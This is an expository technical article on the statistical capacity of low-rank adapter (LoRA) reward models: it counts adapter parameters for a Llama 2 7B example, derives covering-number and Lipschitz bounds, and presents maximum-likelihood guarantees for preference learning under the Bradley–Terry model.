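# Capacity and expressivity of low-rank adapter reward models

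## What low-rank adapters, reward models and capacity terms are

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to steer a language model, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with billions of weights, and retraining all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory because it keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix.

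People use LoRA mainly because it takes less compute and memory than full training, but it also affects a model's capacity, meaning the size of the set of functions that training could produce. Learning theory bounds a trained model's error on new data by a quantity that grows with capacity and shrinks as the number of training examples increases. A LoRA reward model can have fewer than one percent as many free parameters as a fully trained one, so its capacity should be lower and its error bound tighter. It is much less clear whether the bound becomes tight enough to be useful.

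### The reward model and its likelihood

A reward model is a function f(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called the hidden state, at each position. A final layer, the head, uses that vector to predict the next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the standard way to convert a language model into a reward model, which is to join the prompt and response into one sequence, run the model on it, and multiply the hidden state at the last position, h(x, y), by a weight vector w.

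f(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the language models of that name, describes the same replacement of the next-token head with a scalar output. In Xiao and Zhu's version, training then updates the whole network, whereas the LoRA version keeps the pretrained network frozen and updates only the adapters and w.

Scores have no natural unit, so annotators rarely supply them. They supply comparisons: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) of the difference in reward:

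P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻) )

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Maximum likelihood picks the f under which the observed choices are most probable. With n comparisons, and yᵢ⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred in the i-th, that is the same as minimizing

L(f) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( f(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − f(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

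A function that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on any dataset. A reward model that has learned anything must have a lower loss.

The loss contains only differences between two responses to one prompt, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to f leaves it unchanged. Scores of 10.3 and 9.3 fit a comparison exactly as well as 0.3 and −0.7. Therefore, no number of comparisons can determine whether a response to one prompt deserves a higher score than a response to another. A constant bias in the output head has no effect for the same reason. Xiao and Zhu describe a partial remedy, an extra penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards, which keeps scores near zero. The cancellation slightly reduces the number of reward functions to count, since two that differ only by c(x) make identical predictions about comparisons and can count as one.

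### The low-rank adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the adapter. Take a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA, where B has size d_out × r and A has size r × d_in

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and BA has rank at most r. A maps an input of d_in numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to an output of d_out numbers. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so that training begins from the pretrained model. After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than the original.

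The constant α sets the strength of the update. Hu and colleagues found that tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, and they did not tune it. The factor α/r affects capacity only when a theorem limits the size of A and B, in which case it rescales the limit. Without a limit, it has no effect on which updates are reachable, because B can grow to compensate. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) recommends α = 2r, which makes the factor 2 at every rank.

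A rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) parameters per matrix, compared with d_in × d_out for the matrix itself (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a square matrix of width 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, 128 times fewer than the matrix's 16,777,216. This count is very slightly too high because r² of the adapter's parameters are redundant, here 256 of the 131,072, since the pairs (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) have the same product for any invertible r × r matrix G. At rank 2,048, the adapter has as many parameters as the square matrix it modifies.

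Hu and colleagues conjectured that a small r can suffice because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". Here r* denotes the rank of the update that would turn the frozen model into the target model. If r* is small, a small adapter can match the target model without loss. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and said that retraining the entire model could well do better when the task is in a language absent from pretraining.

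Users of low-rank adapters must also choose which matrices to adapt. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, stacks identical layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, in most experiments just the query and value projections. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, traces the common query-and-value default to that work and notes that the experiment behind it never tried the feed-forward matrices. Later results favour wider placement. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on code at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and attention-only adapters did worse than adapters on the feed-forward block or on both blocks. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports the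 same ordering even on small datasets, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes an "all-linear" setting that adapts every weight matrix. These findings come from fine-tuning on code, instructions and reasoning, so applying them to reward models is a reasonable guess.

### A 7-billion-parameter running example

As an arithmetic example, a reward model with the shape of Llama 2 7B could have adapters on all seven linear matrices in each layer and be trained on n = 100,000 comparisons.

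The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 11,008, and 32 key-value heads for 32 attention heads. Because the head counts are equal, the key and value matrices are square, like the query and output matrices. The feed-forward block's three matrices are gate and up, which widen the vector, and down, which narrows it again.

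| Matrix | Size (d_out × d_in) | Adapter parameters per unit of rank | Frozen parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value, output (each) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,777,216 |
| Gate, up (each) | 11,008 × 4,096 | 15,104 | 45,088,768 |
| Down | 4,096 × 11,008 | 15,104 | 45,088,768 |
| One layer, all seven | | 78,080 | 202,375,168 |
| All 32 layers | | 2,498,560 | 6,476,005,376 |

Each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trainable parameters. Rank 16 therefore gives 39,976,960, about 0.6% of the 6.5 billion parameters in the matrices that the adapters modify. The scalar head adds 4,096 weights, a negligible number. At rank 256, which *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* recommends for adapters on all modules where memory allows, the adapters hold 640 million parameters, about a tenth of the number in the frozen matrices.

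*Turbo Connection* (2026) provides a check on the method because it counts parameters for the same seven matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, getting 81,920 per layer per unit of rank. That model has narrower key and value matrices and a wider feed-forward block than Llama 2, and putting the Llama 2 widths into the paper's formula gives 78,080. The count also depends a lot on which matrices are adapted. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts only the query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B, which takes 524,288 parameters per unit of rank across all layers, about a fifth of the figure for all seven matrices.

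The choice of n is also realistic. *Llama 2* lists 122,387 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 176,625 in OpenAI's summarization data and 74,882 in Stanford's data, though Meta's own collection has 1.4 million. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used only 80,000 pairs to train reward models that led a public leaderboard. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is closest to the running example. It uses Llama 2 7B throughout and about 170,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held back for validation.

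### Errors, and ways of measuring capacity

Let F be the class of reward functions that a given set of adapters can produce, f̂ the member of F that training picks, and f* the true reward function. Let R(f) be the expected loss of f on fresh comparisons. Then the excess loss splits in two:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [ min over F of R(f) − R(f*) ] + [ R(f̂) − min over F of R(f) ]

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, the part that remains no matter how much data there is. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) works out the case where the model is a single matrix. Suppose the gap between the target and frozen matrices has singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) of 5, 2 and 0.5. The best rank-1 adapter then misses the target by 2, the best rank-2 adapter misses it by 0.5, and a rank-3 adapter can match it exactly, so r*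 = 3.

*Realizability* is the assumption that f* lies in F, so that the approximation error is zero. In the single-matrix case, it holds at rank 3 and above but fails at lower ranks. It can also fail at every rank. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, no reward function can reproduce their choices, because this would require f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A).

The second bracket is the *estimation error*, the extra error from choosing a reward function using finite data. Suppose F contains two reward functions, one with 70% accuracy on fresh comparisons and the other with 69%. On a sample of 100 comparisons, each accuracy varies by 4 or 5 points, so the worse function may well look better, and picking it loses one point of accuracy. Estimation error also affects real reward models. Meta's team trained the *Llama 2* reward models for a single pass over the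 data because longer training had led to overfitting, and accuracy was still rising as they collected more comparisons.

Raising the rank enlarges F, which never raises the approximation error and may lower it, but can raise the estimation error. Splitting the error into these two parts assumes that training finds the best fit to the sample. Because it may not, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats optimization as a third problem alongside approximation and generalization.

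Bounding the estimation error requires a measure of how big F is. F is infinite, so we can't count its members, but many of them are nearly identical. The *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within distance ε of one of them. For the functions f(z) = az, with a and z both between 0 and 1 and distance defined as the largest gap at any z, the five functions with a = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 suffice at ε = 0.1. Covering d such coefficients, each to the same accuracy, takes 5^d points, and the logarithm of 5^d is about 1.6d. Parameter counts enter statistical bounds through the logarithm of the covering number, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters and only slowly as ε shrinks. For adapters, d is replaced by r(d_in + d_out), summed over the matrices, though a perturbation in one layer also passes through all the later ones.

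For comparisons, the functions to cover are the preference probabilities. If two reward functions are within ε of each other everywhere, their reward differences are within 2ε. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so their preference probabilities are within ε/2.

The related *bracketing number* is the smallest number of pairs of functions, a lower and an upper one at most ε apart, such that every member of F lies between the two functions of some pair. In the same toy class at ε = 0.2, five pairs are enough: 0 and 0.2z, 0.2z and 0.4z, and so on up to z. Brackets suit maximum likelihood because the upper function of a pair bounds the likelihood of every function below it.

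*Rademacher complexity* works differently. Flip a fair coin for each of the n data points to get signs sᵢ = ±1, find the function in the class that correlates best with these random signs, and average over the coin flips:

E [ max over F of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

A class with one function has a Rademacher complexity of 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the data has a complexity of 1. This measure is attractive because it can be bounded without counting parameters. Suppose that only the head is trained, that w has length at most 1, and that the two hidden states in each comparison differ by a vector of length at most 1. The Rademacher complexity of the reward differences over n comparisons is then at most 1/√n, or about 0.003 for 100,000 comparisons. This bound does not depend on the number of entries in w, which is 4,096 here.

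The *capacity term* of a bound is the part that grows with the size of the class, here usually log N(ε)/n or its bracketing counterpart. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than what holds trivially. For example, an upper bound of 80% on a reward model's error rate is vacuous even if it is correct, because random guessing has an error rate of 50%. Zhao notes that bounds of this kind can be correct but numerically loose.

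A bound on a reward model's error must be fairly tight to be useful. The *Llama 2* helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time on Meta's own helpfulness test set and 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so its error rates were about 37% and 28%. Bounds only 13 and 22 percentage points above those rates would reach 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

In the running example, full training would have about 65,000 free parameters per comparison. Rank 16 reduces this to 400, and rank 1 to 25. At these ratios, a capacity term that counts each parameter separately is unlikely to fall below one. It is therefore unclear whether replacing billions of parameters with r(d_in + d_out) per matrix gives a usable bound or only a smaller one that is still far too large.

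## Counting the reward functions a rank-r adapter can reach

The count of 400 parameters per comparison at rank 16 is only a proxy for capacity. A statistical bound requires the logarithm of a covering number. For an adapter, we get this by covering the possible updates BA and then working out how far apart two reward functions can be when their updates are close. The first step is classical matrix theory, but the second depends on the network and can make the logarithm several times larger.

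### Covering the low-rank matrices

The distance between two matrices here is the Frobenius norm of their difference, ‖M − M′‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For d_out × d_in matrices with rank at most r and Frobenius norm exactly 1, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, proved that

log N(ε) ≤ r(d_out + d_in + 1) log(9/ε)

They needed the result to study how many random measurements suffice to recover a low-rank matrix. An adapter's update can have any size up to some limit, so counting adapters requires a version that covers the unit ball (norm at most 1). Ge and Xu (2025) proved that version by the same argument in *On the Performance of Amplitude-Based Models for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, with the slightly smaller 1 + 6/ε in place of 9/ε.

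The proof starts from a fact about volumes. Take the unit ball of any norm in p dimensions, or any subset of it, and choose points from it one at a time, each more than ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the set now lies within ε of a chosen point, so the chosen points form a cover. Balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap, and all of these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes, there are at most

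((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))^p = (1 + 2/ε)^p ≤ (3/ε)^p

chosen points when ε ≤ 1. Applied directly to the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this gives p = 16,777,216, which ignores the rank.

To use the rank, factor the matrix. Any M of rank at most r equals UDVᵀ, where U has r orthonormal columns of length d_out, V has r orthonormal columns of length d_in, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the r singular values. If ‖M‖_F ≤ 1, the squares of the singular values sum to at most 1. Now cover each factor separately to accuracy ε/3:

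| Factor | Number of entries | Distance used | Points needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | r · d_out | Largest distance between matching columns | (9/ε)^(r·d_out) |
| V | r · d_in | Largest distance between matching columns | (9/ε)^(r·d_in) |
| D | r | Frobenius | (9/ε)^r |

Multiplying the three counts gives (9/ε)^(r(d_out + d_in + 1)) combinations, whose logarithm is the bound. It remains to check that some combination M′ = U′D′V′ᵀ always lies within ε of M. Take the nearest chosen point for each factor and split the difference:

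M − M′ = (U − U′)DVᵀ + U′(D − D′)Vᵀ + U′D′(V − V′)ᵀ

Multiplying by a matrix with orthonormal columns leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, so the middle term has norm ‖D − D′‖_F ≤ ε/3. In the first term, column i of U − U′ has length at most ε/3, and D multiplies it by the i-th singular value. Since the squared singular values sum to at most 1, the term has norm at most ε/3. The same argument bounds the norm of the last term by ε/3, so the sum of the three terms has norm at most ε.

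Comparing U and U′ column by column avoids an extra factor of √r inside the logarithm. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the Frobenius distance for U and V instead and so includes this factor. At rank 16, it adds 1.4 to a logarithm that is usually between 5 and 20.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 131,088 × 6.8, or about 890,000. The volume argument without the rank limit gives 96 million for the same matrix. The ratio between the bounds is 107, less than the ratio of 128 between the parameter counts, because splitting ε three ways makes the rank-16 bound larger.

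The bound is not much larger than the true number of distinguishable matrices. Arunan quotes a classical packing result that, for square matrices of width d, the same unit ball contains at least exp(c·r·d) matrices of rank at most r that are all at least 1/4 apart, where c is a constant. A cover with ε below 1/8 needs a different point for each of them. So the logarithm of the number of distinguishable matrices is proportional to r·d, though distinguishable matrices need not produce distinguishable reward functions.

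Replacing the hard limit on rank with a softer limit makes the bound much larger. A matrix with rank at most r and Frobenius norm at most 1 has singular values that sum to at most √r. Ge and Xu also covered the larger set that keeps this limit on the sum but drops the limit on rank, and their bound on log N(ε) is 24r(d_out + d_in + 1)/ε³. At ε = 0.1, this bound is 24,000 times r(d_out + d_in + 1), compared with 4.5 times under the rank limit. Both are upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller.

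### From updates to reward functions

An adapter usually modifies many matrices, say K of them. Let S_k bound the Frobenius norm of the update to matrix k, including the factor α/r. Rescaling the unit ball to radius S_k changes 9/ε to 9S_k/ε. All combinations of one point from each matrix's cover form a cover of the updates together, so the sizes of the covers multiply and their logarithms add.

Next, suppose that moving the update in matrix k by a distance t never changes any score by more than Λ_k·t. The number Λ_k is a *Lipschitz constant*. If the cover for matrix k has accuracy ε/(KΛ_k), each matrix contributes at most ε/K to the error in the score, and the K contributions add up to at most ε. Therefore

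log N(ε) ≤ Σₖ r(d_out,k + d_in,k + 1) log(9K·S_k·Λ_k/ε)

now counts reward functions, with distance defined as the largest gap in score on any prompt and response. The Lipschitz constant appears only inside the logarithm because of how covers grow. In p dimensions, making a cover ten times finer multiplies the number of points by 10^p, which adds 2.3p to the logarithm. A Lipschitz constant of 10 requires exactly that refinement. Doubling the rank, in contrast, doubles the entire sum.

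Arunan carries out this step for a single adapted matrix whose output passes through a function g. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g and no input is longer than ρ, then Λ = L_g·ρ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, do the same for reward models trained on comparisons, with one d_out × d_in matrix per user, and then extend the argument to the bracketing number. They convert the cover of rewards into a cover of preference probabilities. Around each probability p′ in that cover, they place a lower function p′ − ε/4 and an upper function p′ + ε/4, and they do the same for the opposite outcome, 1 − p′. The gap for each outcome is ε/2, so the bracket has total width ε.

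For accuracy 1/n, Liu and colleagues get a log bracketing number of order r(d_out + d_in) log n for one user's adapter, compared with d_out·d_in·log n for full training. With separate adapters for N users, it is N times that of a single adapter. When all users share the matrix B, it drops to order r(d_out + N·d_in) log n. For five users, rank 16 and width 4,096, sharing B reduces the factor multiplying log n from 655,360 to 393,216.

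### The Lipschitz constant of a deep network

Liu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant exists and absorb it into the O-notation. This is harmless if the constant is moderate, but in a deep network the constant may be large.

Suppose a two-layer network computes x → W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is an activation function with slope at most 1, such as ReLU. An error in the first layer can grow by a factor of up to s₂ before it reaches the output, where s₂ is the spectral norm of W₂, the most it can stretch any vector. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, therefore cover the first layer's outputs to accuracy ε/(2s₂) and the second layer's to accuracy ε/2, for a total of ε. With more layers, an error in layer k passes through every later layer, and the vector it acts on has already passed through every earlier one. So Λ_k is at most the length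 of the input times the product of the spectral norms of all the other layers. These are the norms of the adapted matrices, and layer k's can exceed the norm of its frozen matrix by as much as S_k.

The Lipschitz constants also multiply across the blocks of a transformer. Each attention or feed-forward block's output is added to its input, so the sum stretches differences by at most 1 plus the block's Lipschitz constant. Attention weights depend on products of hidden vectors, so attention has a finite constant only if those vectors have limited length. Normalization layers limit the length, but they do so by dividing each hidden vector by its original length, which amplifies differences when that length is small.

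The running example has 64 blocks and K = 224 adapted matrices. At rank 16, the sum of r(d_out + d_in + 1) over these matrices is 39,980,544. The table sets every S_k to 1 and ε to 1/n = 0.00001. The values of Λ are illustrative, and the last one assumes that each block stretches differences tenfold.

| Λ | log(9KΛ/ε) | log N(ε), at most | Divided by n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 764 million | 7,600 |
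| 10⁶ | 32.9 | 1.3 billion | 13,200 |
| 10⁶⁴ | 166.5 | 6.7 billion | 66,600 |

Even the first row's value, 7,600, is about 11,000 times log 2, the loss of a reward model that has learned nothing. Rank 1 would reduce the 7,600 to about 480.

The norms in the last row affect the bound even though they appear only inside the logarithm. The logarithm of a product of L norms is a sum of L logarithms, which adds a factor of L. Ledent and colleagues point this out about their own result, which requires on the order of W·r·L² examples, up to logarithms, for a network of width W and depth L whose weight matrices have rank r. One factor of L counts the layers, and the other comes from the logarithm of the product of norms. Some authors absorb the second factor into their notation, but Ledent and colleagues write it out because the formula then agrees, at full rank, with known lower bounds on the VC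 dimension, an older measure of capacity.

Adding 147 to the bound is still much better than multiplying it by 10⁶⁴. That multiplication would happen in the norm-based bounds that Ledent and colleagues review, which avoid counting parameters but scale with the product of spectral norms, and it would make them too large to be useful. Their own theorem interpolates between the two approaches. It counts parameters for the large singular values of each matrix and uses norms for the small ones, and the exponent on the product of spectral norms falls to zero as the theorem approaches a pure parameter count.

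They also replace part of the product with the lengths of hidden vectors measured on the training data. These lengths are usually far smaller than the worst case, so the bound can often be much tighter. The theorems cover feed-forward and convolutional networks, and extending this method to a transformer reward model would need a new proof.

### Why the update needs a size limit

Without the limits S_k, the count is infinite at every rank. If M is a rank-1 matrix of norm 1, then its multiples 3εM, 6εM, 9εM and so on are so far apart that no point lies within ε of two of them. No finite cover therefore exists.

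Converting scores to probabilities doesn't solve this in general, even though probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is t·a, where t is the scale of the update and a depends on the responses. At a = 1/t, the scale t gives a preference probability of 73% and the scale 10t gives 99.995%. If the responses allow arbitrarily small values of a, the scales 1, 10, 100 and so on give infinitely many probability functions, any two of which differ by at least 0.26 on some comparison.

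Standard LoRA training places no hard limit on BA, though weight decay and a finite number of steps keep it from growing indefinitely. Fortunately, nobody has to choose S before training. One can prove the bound for S = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, giving each case a share of the permitted failure probability, and then use the smallest S that fits the trained adapter. If each doubling gets half the share of the previous one, a limit of 2²⁰ adds only about 14 to a quantity in the hundreds of millions. Ledent and colleagues use a step of this kind for their norms. (An adapter stored in a fixed number of bits has a finite count for a different reason, since it can take only finitely many values.)

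Arunan limits the product ‖B‖_F‖A‖_F, which is easier to control during training than ‖BA‖_F. This limit is somewhat stricter because the smallest value of ‖B‖_F‖A‖_F over all factorizations of an update is the sum of the update's singular values, which can be √r times its Frobenius norm when the update has rank r. The difference again affects only the logarithm.

### Redundant parameters

The count so far charges for every entry of the factors, including the r² that are redundant because (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) give the same update. Without those, the set of rank-r updates has dimension

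r(d_out + d_in) − r² = r(d_out + d_in − r)

The singular-vector form gives the same answer. Orthonormality imposes r(r + 1)/2 conditions on the r columns of U and as many on those of V. Subtracting r(r + 1) from r(d_out + d_in) and adding the r singular values gives r(d_out + d_in − r). The covering proof treats the columns as free of these conditions, so its exponent, r(d_out + d_in + 1), slightly exceeds even the parameter count.

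This redundancy hardly matters at small ranks. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the redundant share of the parameters is only 3% at rank 256. It reaches one half at rank 4,096, where the two factors have 33.5 million entries and the matrix they produce has 16.8 million. In the running example at rank 16, 57,344 of the 39,976,960 adapter parameters are redundant.

### The scalar-head case

A reward model outputs one number, which can make most of an adapter's parameters irrelevant. The derivation below does not come from a published source.

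Suppose the adapted matrix is the last one before the head, with nothing in between. Let h be its input vector, which the frozen layers determine, and let w be the head's weight vector. Then

f(x, y) = w · (W₀ + BA)h = w · W₀h + v · h, where v = AᵀBᵀw

The adapter affects the score only through v, a vector with d_in entries. A rank-1 adapter can produce any v, because if B is the column w/‖w‖² and A is the row vᵀ, then w · BAh equals v · h. Raising the rank therefore adds no reward functions. At rank 16 and width 4,096, the adapter has 131,072 parameters, 32 times the 4,096 dimensions of the space of reward functions it can reach.

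The case w = (1, 0, …, 0) shows why. The score is the first entry of (W₀ + BA)h, which depends on BA only through its first row, and a single row has rank at most 1.

Limiting the size of the update doesn't change the conclusion. If ‖BA‖_F ≤ S, then v has length at most S‖w‖, and the rank-1 adapter above reaches every such v with an update of norm ‖v‖/‖w‖ ≤ S. Training w as well makes the adapter even less useful. If W₀ is square and invertible and sizes aren't limited, training w alone can reach every linear function of h, so the adapter adds no new ones.

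This is consistent with the packing result, because two matrices can be far apart and still give the same scores if they differ only in directions orthogonal to w. It also agrees with Ledent and colleagues' result for linear networks, where the layers multiply out to one matrix with C outputs and d inputs. The number of examples needed grows as (C + d) times the rank of that matrix. With one output, the matrix is a single row of rank at most 1, so the number grows as d + 1 regardless of how many parameters the separate layers have.

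Real reward models differ from this case in two ways. First, Llama models normalize the final hidden state before the head, dividing u = (W₀ + BA)h by its root-mean-square size. The score becomes √d · (w · u)/‖u‖, where d is the width of u and w absorbs the layer's fixed scaling weights. The numerator still depends only on v, but ‖u‖ depends on all of BA. For example, if d = 2, w = (1, 0), h = (1, 1) and W₀ is the identity, then with no update u = (1, 1) and the score is 1. An update that adds 1 to the lower-right entry of W₀ changes u to (1, 2) and lowers the score to 0.63, although v is still zero. Without normalization, the score would be 1 in both cases.

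Adapters in earlier layers also break the equality, since later layers are nonlinear. For a small update, the change in the score is approximately g · BAh, summed over token positions, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapted matrix's output. At a scalar head g is always w, but in earlier layers it varies with the prompt, the response and the position, so different inputs depend on different directions of BA. If all these gradients lie in a space of s dimensions, projecting BA onto that space leaves every score unchanged to first order and reduces the rank of the update to at most s. Ranks above s therefore add nothing to first order. The scalar head is the case s = 1. For a matrix in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter model, s could be as large as the width, and then this argument gives no useful limit on the rank.

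In the running example, the matrix closest to the head is the last layer's down matrix, which has 11,008 inputs and 241,664 adapter parameters at rank 16. Without a final normalization, those parameters would give only 11,008 dimensions of reward functions. Subtracting the surplus parameters and the 57,344 redundant ones would lower the count by about 288,000, or 0.7% of the 40 million. Any large reduction would have to come from the other 223 matrices, and would require gradients that span far fewer directions than the model's width.

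## Turning the count into a guarantee for rewards learned from comparisons

A covering or bracketing number only measures the size of a class. To bound a trained reward model's error, we also need the fact that training picks the function with the highest likelihood. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for any class of reward functions with a finite bracketing number, which includes adapters with a size limit.

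### The maximum-likelihood guarantee

For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, let Δ_f = f(x, y) − f(x, y′) be the reward difference and p_f = σ(Δ_f) the preference probability. Let N_b(ε) be the bracketing number of these probabilities. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward function f*.
- f* lies in the class F (realizability, which is a question about what adapters can express).
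- Every function in F takes values between 0 and some number b.
- The n pairs of responses are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate f̂ satisfies

E[ (Δ_f̂ − Δ_f*)² ] ≤ c · κ² · log( N_b(1/n)/δ ) / n

The average on the left is over fresh pairs from the same distribution. The factor κ depends only on b, and c is a constant that Zhan and colleagues leave unspecified. For large classes, the failure probability δ has little effect, since δ = 0.01 adds only 4.6 to the logarithm, and the bound depends mainly on the capacity term log N_b(1/n)/n.

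*LEASE* (2024), a paper on learning policies from few comparisons, uses a version of the guarantee for the training pairs. The sum of squared errors in preference probability over all n training comparisons is at most a constant times log(N_b(1/n)/δ). Because this version doesn't cover new prompts, it needs weaker assumptions about where the pairs come from.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The proof rules out bad reward functions one at a time and then pays for the number of functions it had to rule out. Suppose that people prefer the first response 80% of the time and a wrong reward function predicts 60%. Take the ratio of the likelihood under the wrong function to the likelihood under the true one. The expected square root of this ratio after one comparison is

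√(0.6 × 0.8) + √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.976

After 1,000 independent comparisons, the mean is 0.976¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. By Markov's inequality (a positive quantity with a small mean is rarely large), the wrong function has at most that chance of fitting the data as well as the truth. With N wrong functions, the chance that any of them fits as well is at most N times larger. To keep this bound small, the number of comparisons n has to grow in proportion to log N.

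For an infinite class, the first part of the argument shows that no function in F has a log-likelihood far above that of f*. The upper function g of any bracket lies at most 1/n above a genuine pair of probabilities, so its values for the two possible outcomes add up to at most 1 + 1/n. The expected ratio of g to the true probability is therefore at most 1 + 1/n for each comparison, and the expected product of these ratios over all n comparisons is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ ≤ e. Applying Markov's inequality to every bracket shows that, with probability 1 − δ, no upper function has a log-likelihood more than 1 + log(N_b/δ) above that of f*. Every member of F lies below some upper function, so the same limit holds for all of F.

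The other part shows that functions far from f* fit noticeably worse. Define the squared Hellinger distance between two preference probabilities p and q as

H² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²

The expected square root in the example above is exactly 1 − H²/2. The same argument then gives, up to small corrections for the width of the brackets,

E[H²] ≤ ( log-likelihood of f* − log-likelihood of f + 2 log(N_b/δ) ) / n

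Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work for this step instead of proving it. If f* is in F, then f̂ fits the data at least as well as f* does, so the difference in log-likelihood is zero or negative. Since (p − q)² never exceeds H², we get

E[ (p_f̂ − p_f*)² ] ≤ about 2 · log(N_b(1/n)/δ) / n

Here the constant is explicit, which will help in judging whether the bound is useful. It remains to convert probabilities into rewards.

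### Why κ grows exponentially with the reward range

The logistic function is nearly flat when one response is much better than the other, so a large error in reward produces only a tiny error in probability. κ is the inverse of the smallest slope that the logistic function has between −b and b:

κ = 1/σ′(b) = e^b + 2 + e^(−b)

By the mean value theorem, an error of t in probability corresponds to an error of at most κt in the reward difference. Squaring this bound gives the κ² in the guarantee.

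| Reward range b | Preference probability at a difference of b | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

Some of this growth reflects a real limit on what we can learn from comparisons. If the true reward difference is 8, people pick the worse response about 3.4 times in 10,000. If it is 10, they pick it about 0.5 times in 10,000. Distinguishing 8 from 10 therefore takes thousands of comparisons, while distinguishing 0 from 2 takes only a few dozen.

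The square on κ can be avoided, though, by bounding the reward difference directly by the Hellinger distance H, which Zhan and colleagues do not do. When a preference is nearly certain, one comparison that goes the other way is strong evidence, and the Hellinger distance accounts for this. The resulting bound is (Δ_f − Δ_f*)² ≤ 5κH², which changes the constant in the guarantee from about 2κ² to about 10κ. At b = 5, the constant falls from 45,000 to 1,500, but it still grows exponentially in b.

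κ also assumes the worst case, since it uses the slope at the edge of the range even if few comparisons lie there. It matters most in tasks with many steps, where rewards add up and b can grow with the number of steps. For such tasks, Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between single actions. Then b is replaced by a limit on how much one action can change the eventual reward, which can be much smaller. And anyone who only needs preference probabilities can use the earlier inequality and leave κ out altogether.

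### The confidence set and cautious policies

A policy trained to maximize f̂ will look for responses that f̂ scores too highly. One defence is to consider every reward function that fits the data almost as well as f̂ and to choose a policy that does well under all of them. Zhan and colleagues define this confidence set through the total log-likelihood ℓ(f) of the n comparisons:

{ f in F : ℓ(f) ≥ ℓ(f̂) − ζ }, with ζ = c′ · log( N_b(1/n)/δ )

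The same logarithm therefore bounds the error and sets the width of the confidence set. The first part of the proof shows that f* is in the set with high probability, and c′ can be close to 1 for large classes. The second part shows that every member of the set is close to f*, with a constant of about 3 instead of 2. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same lemma and also converts the likelihood set into a bound on distances between probabilities.

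Their algorithm, FREEHAND, then picks the policy π with the best worst case:

maximize over π: min over f in the set of [ J(π; f) − J(μ; f) ]
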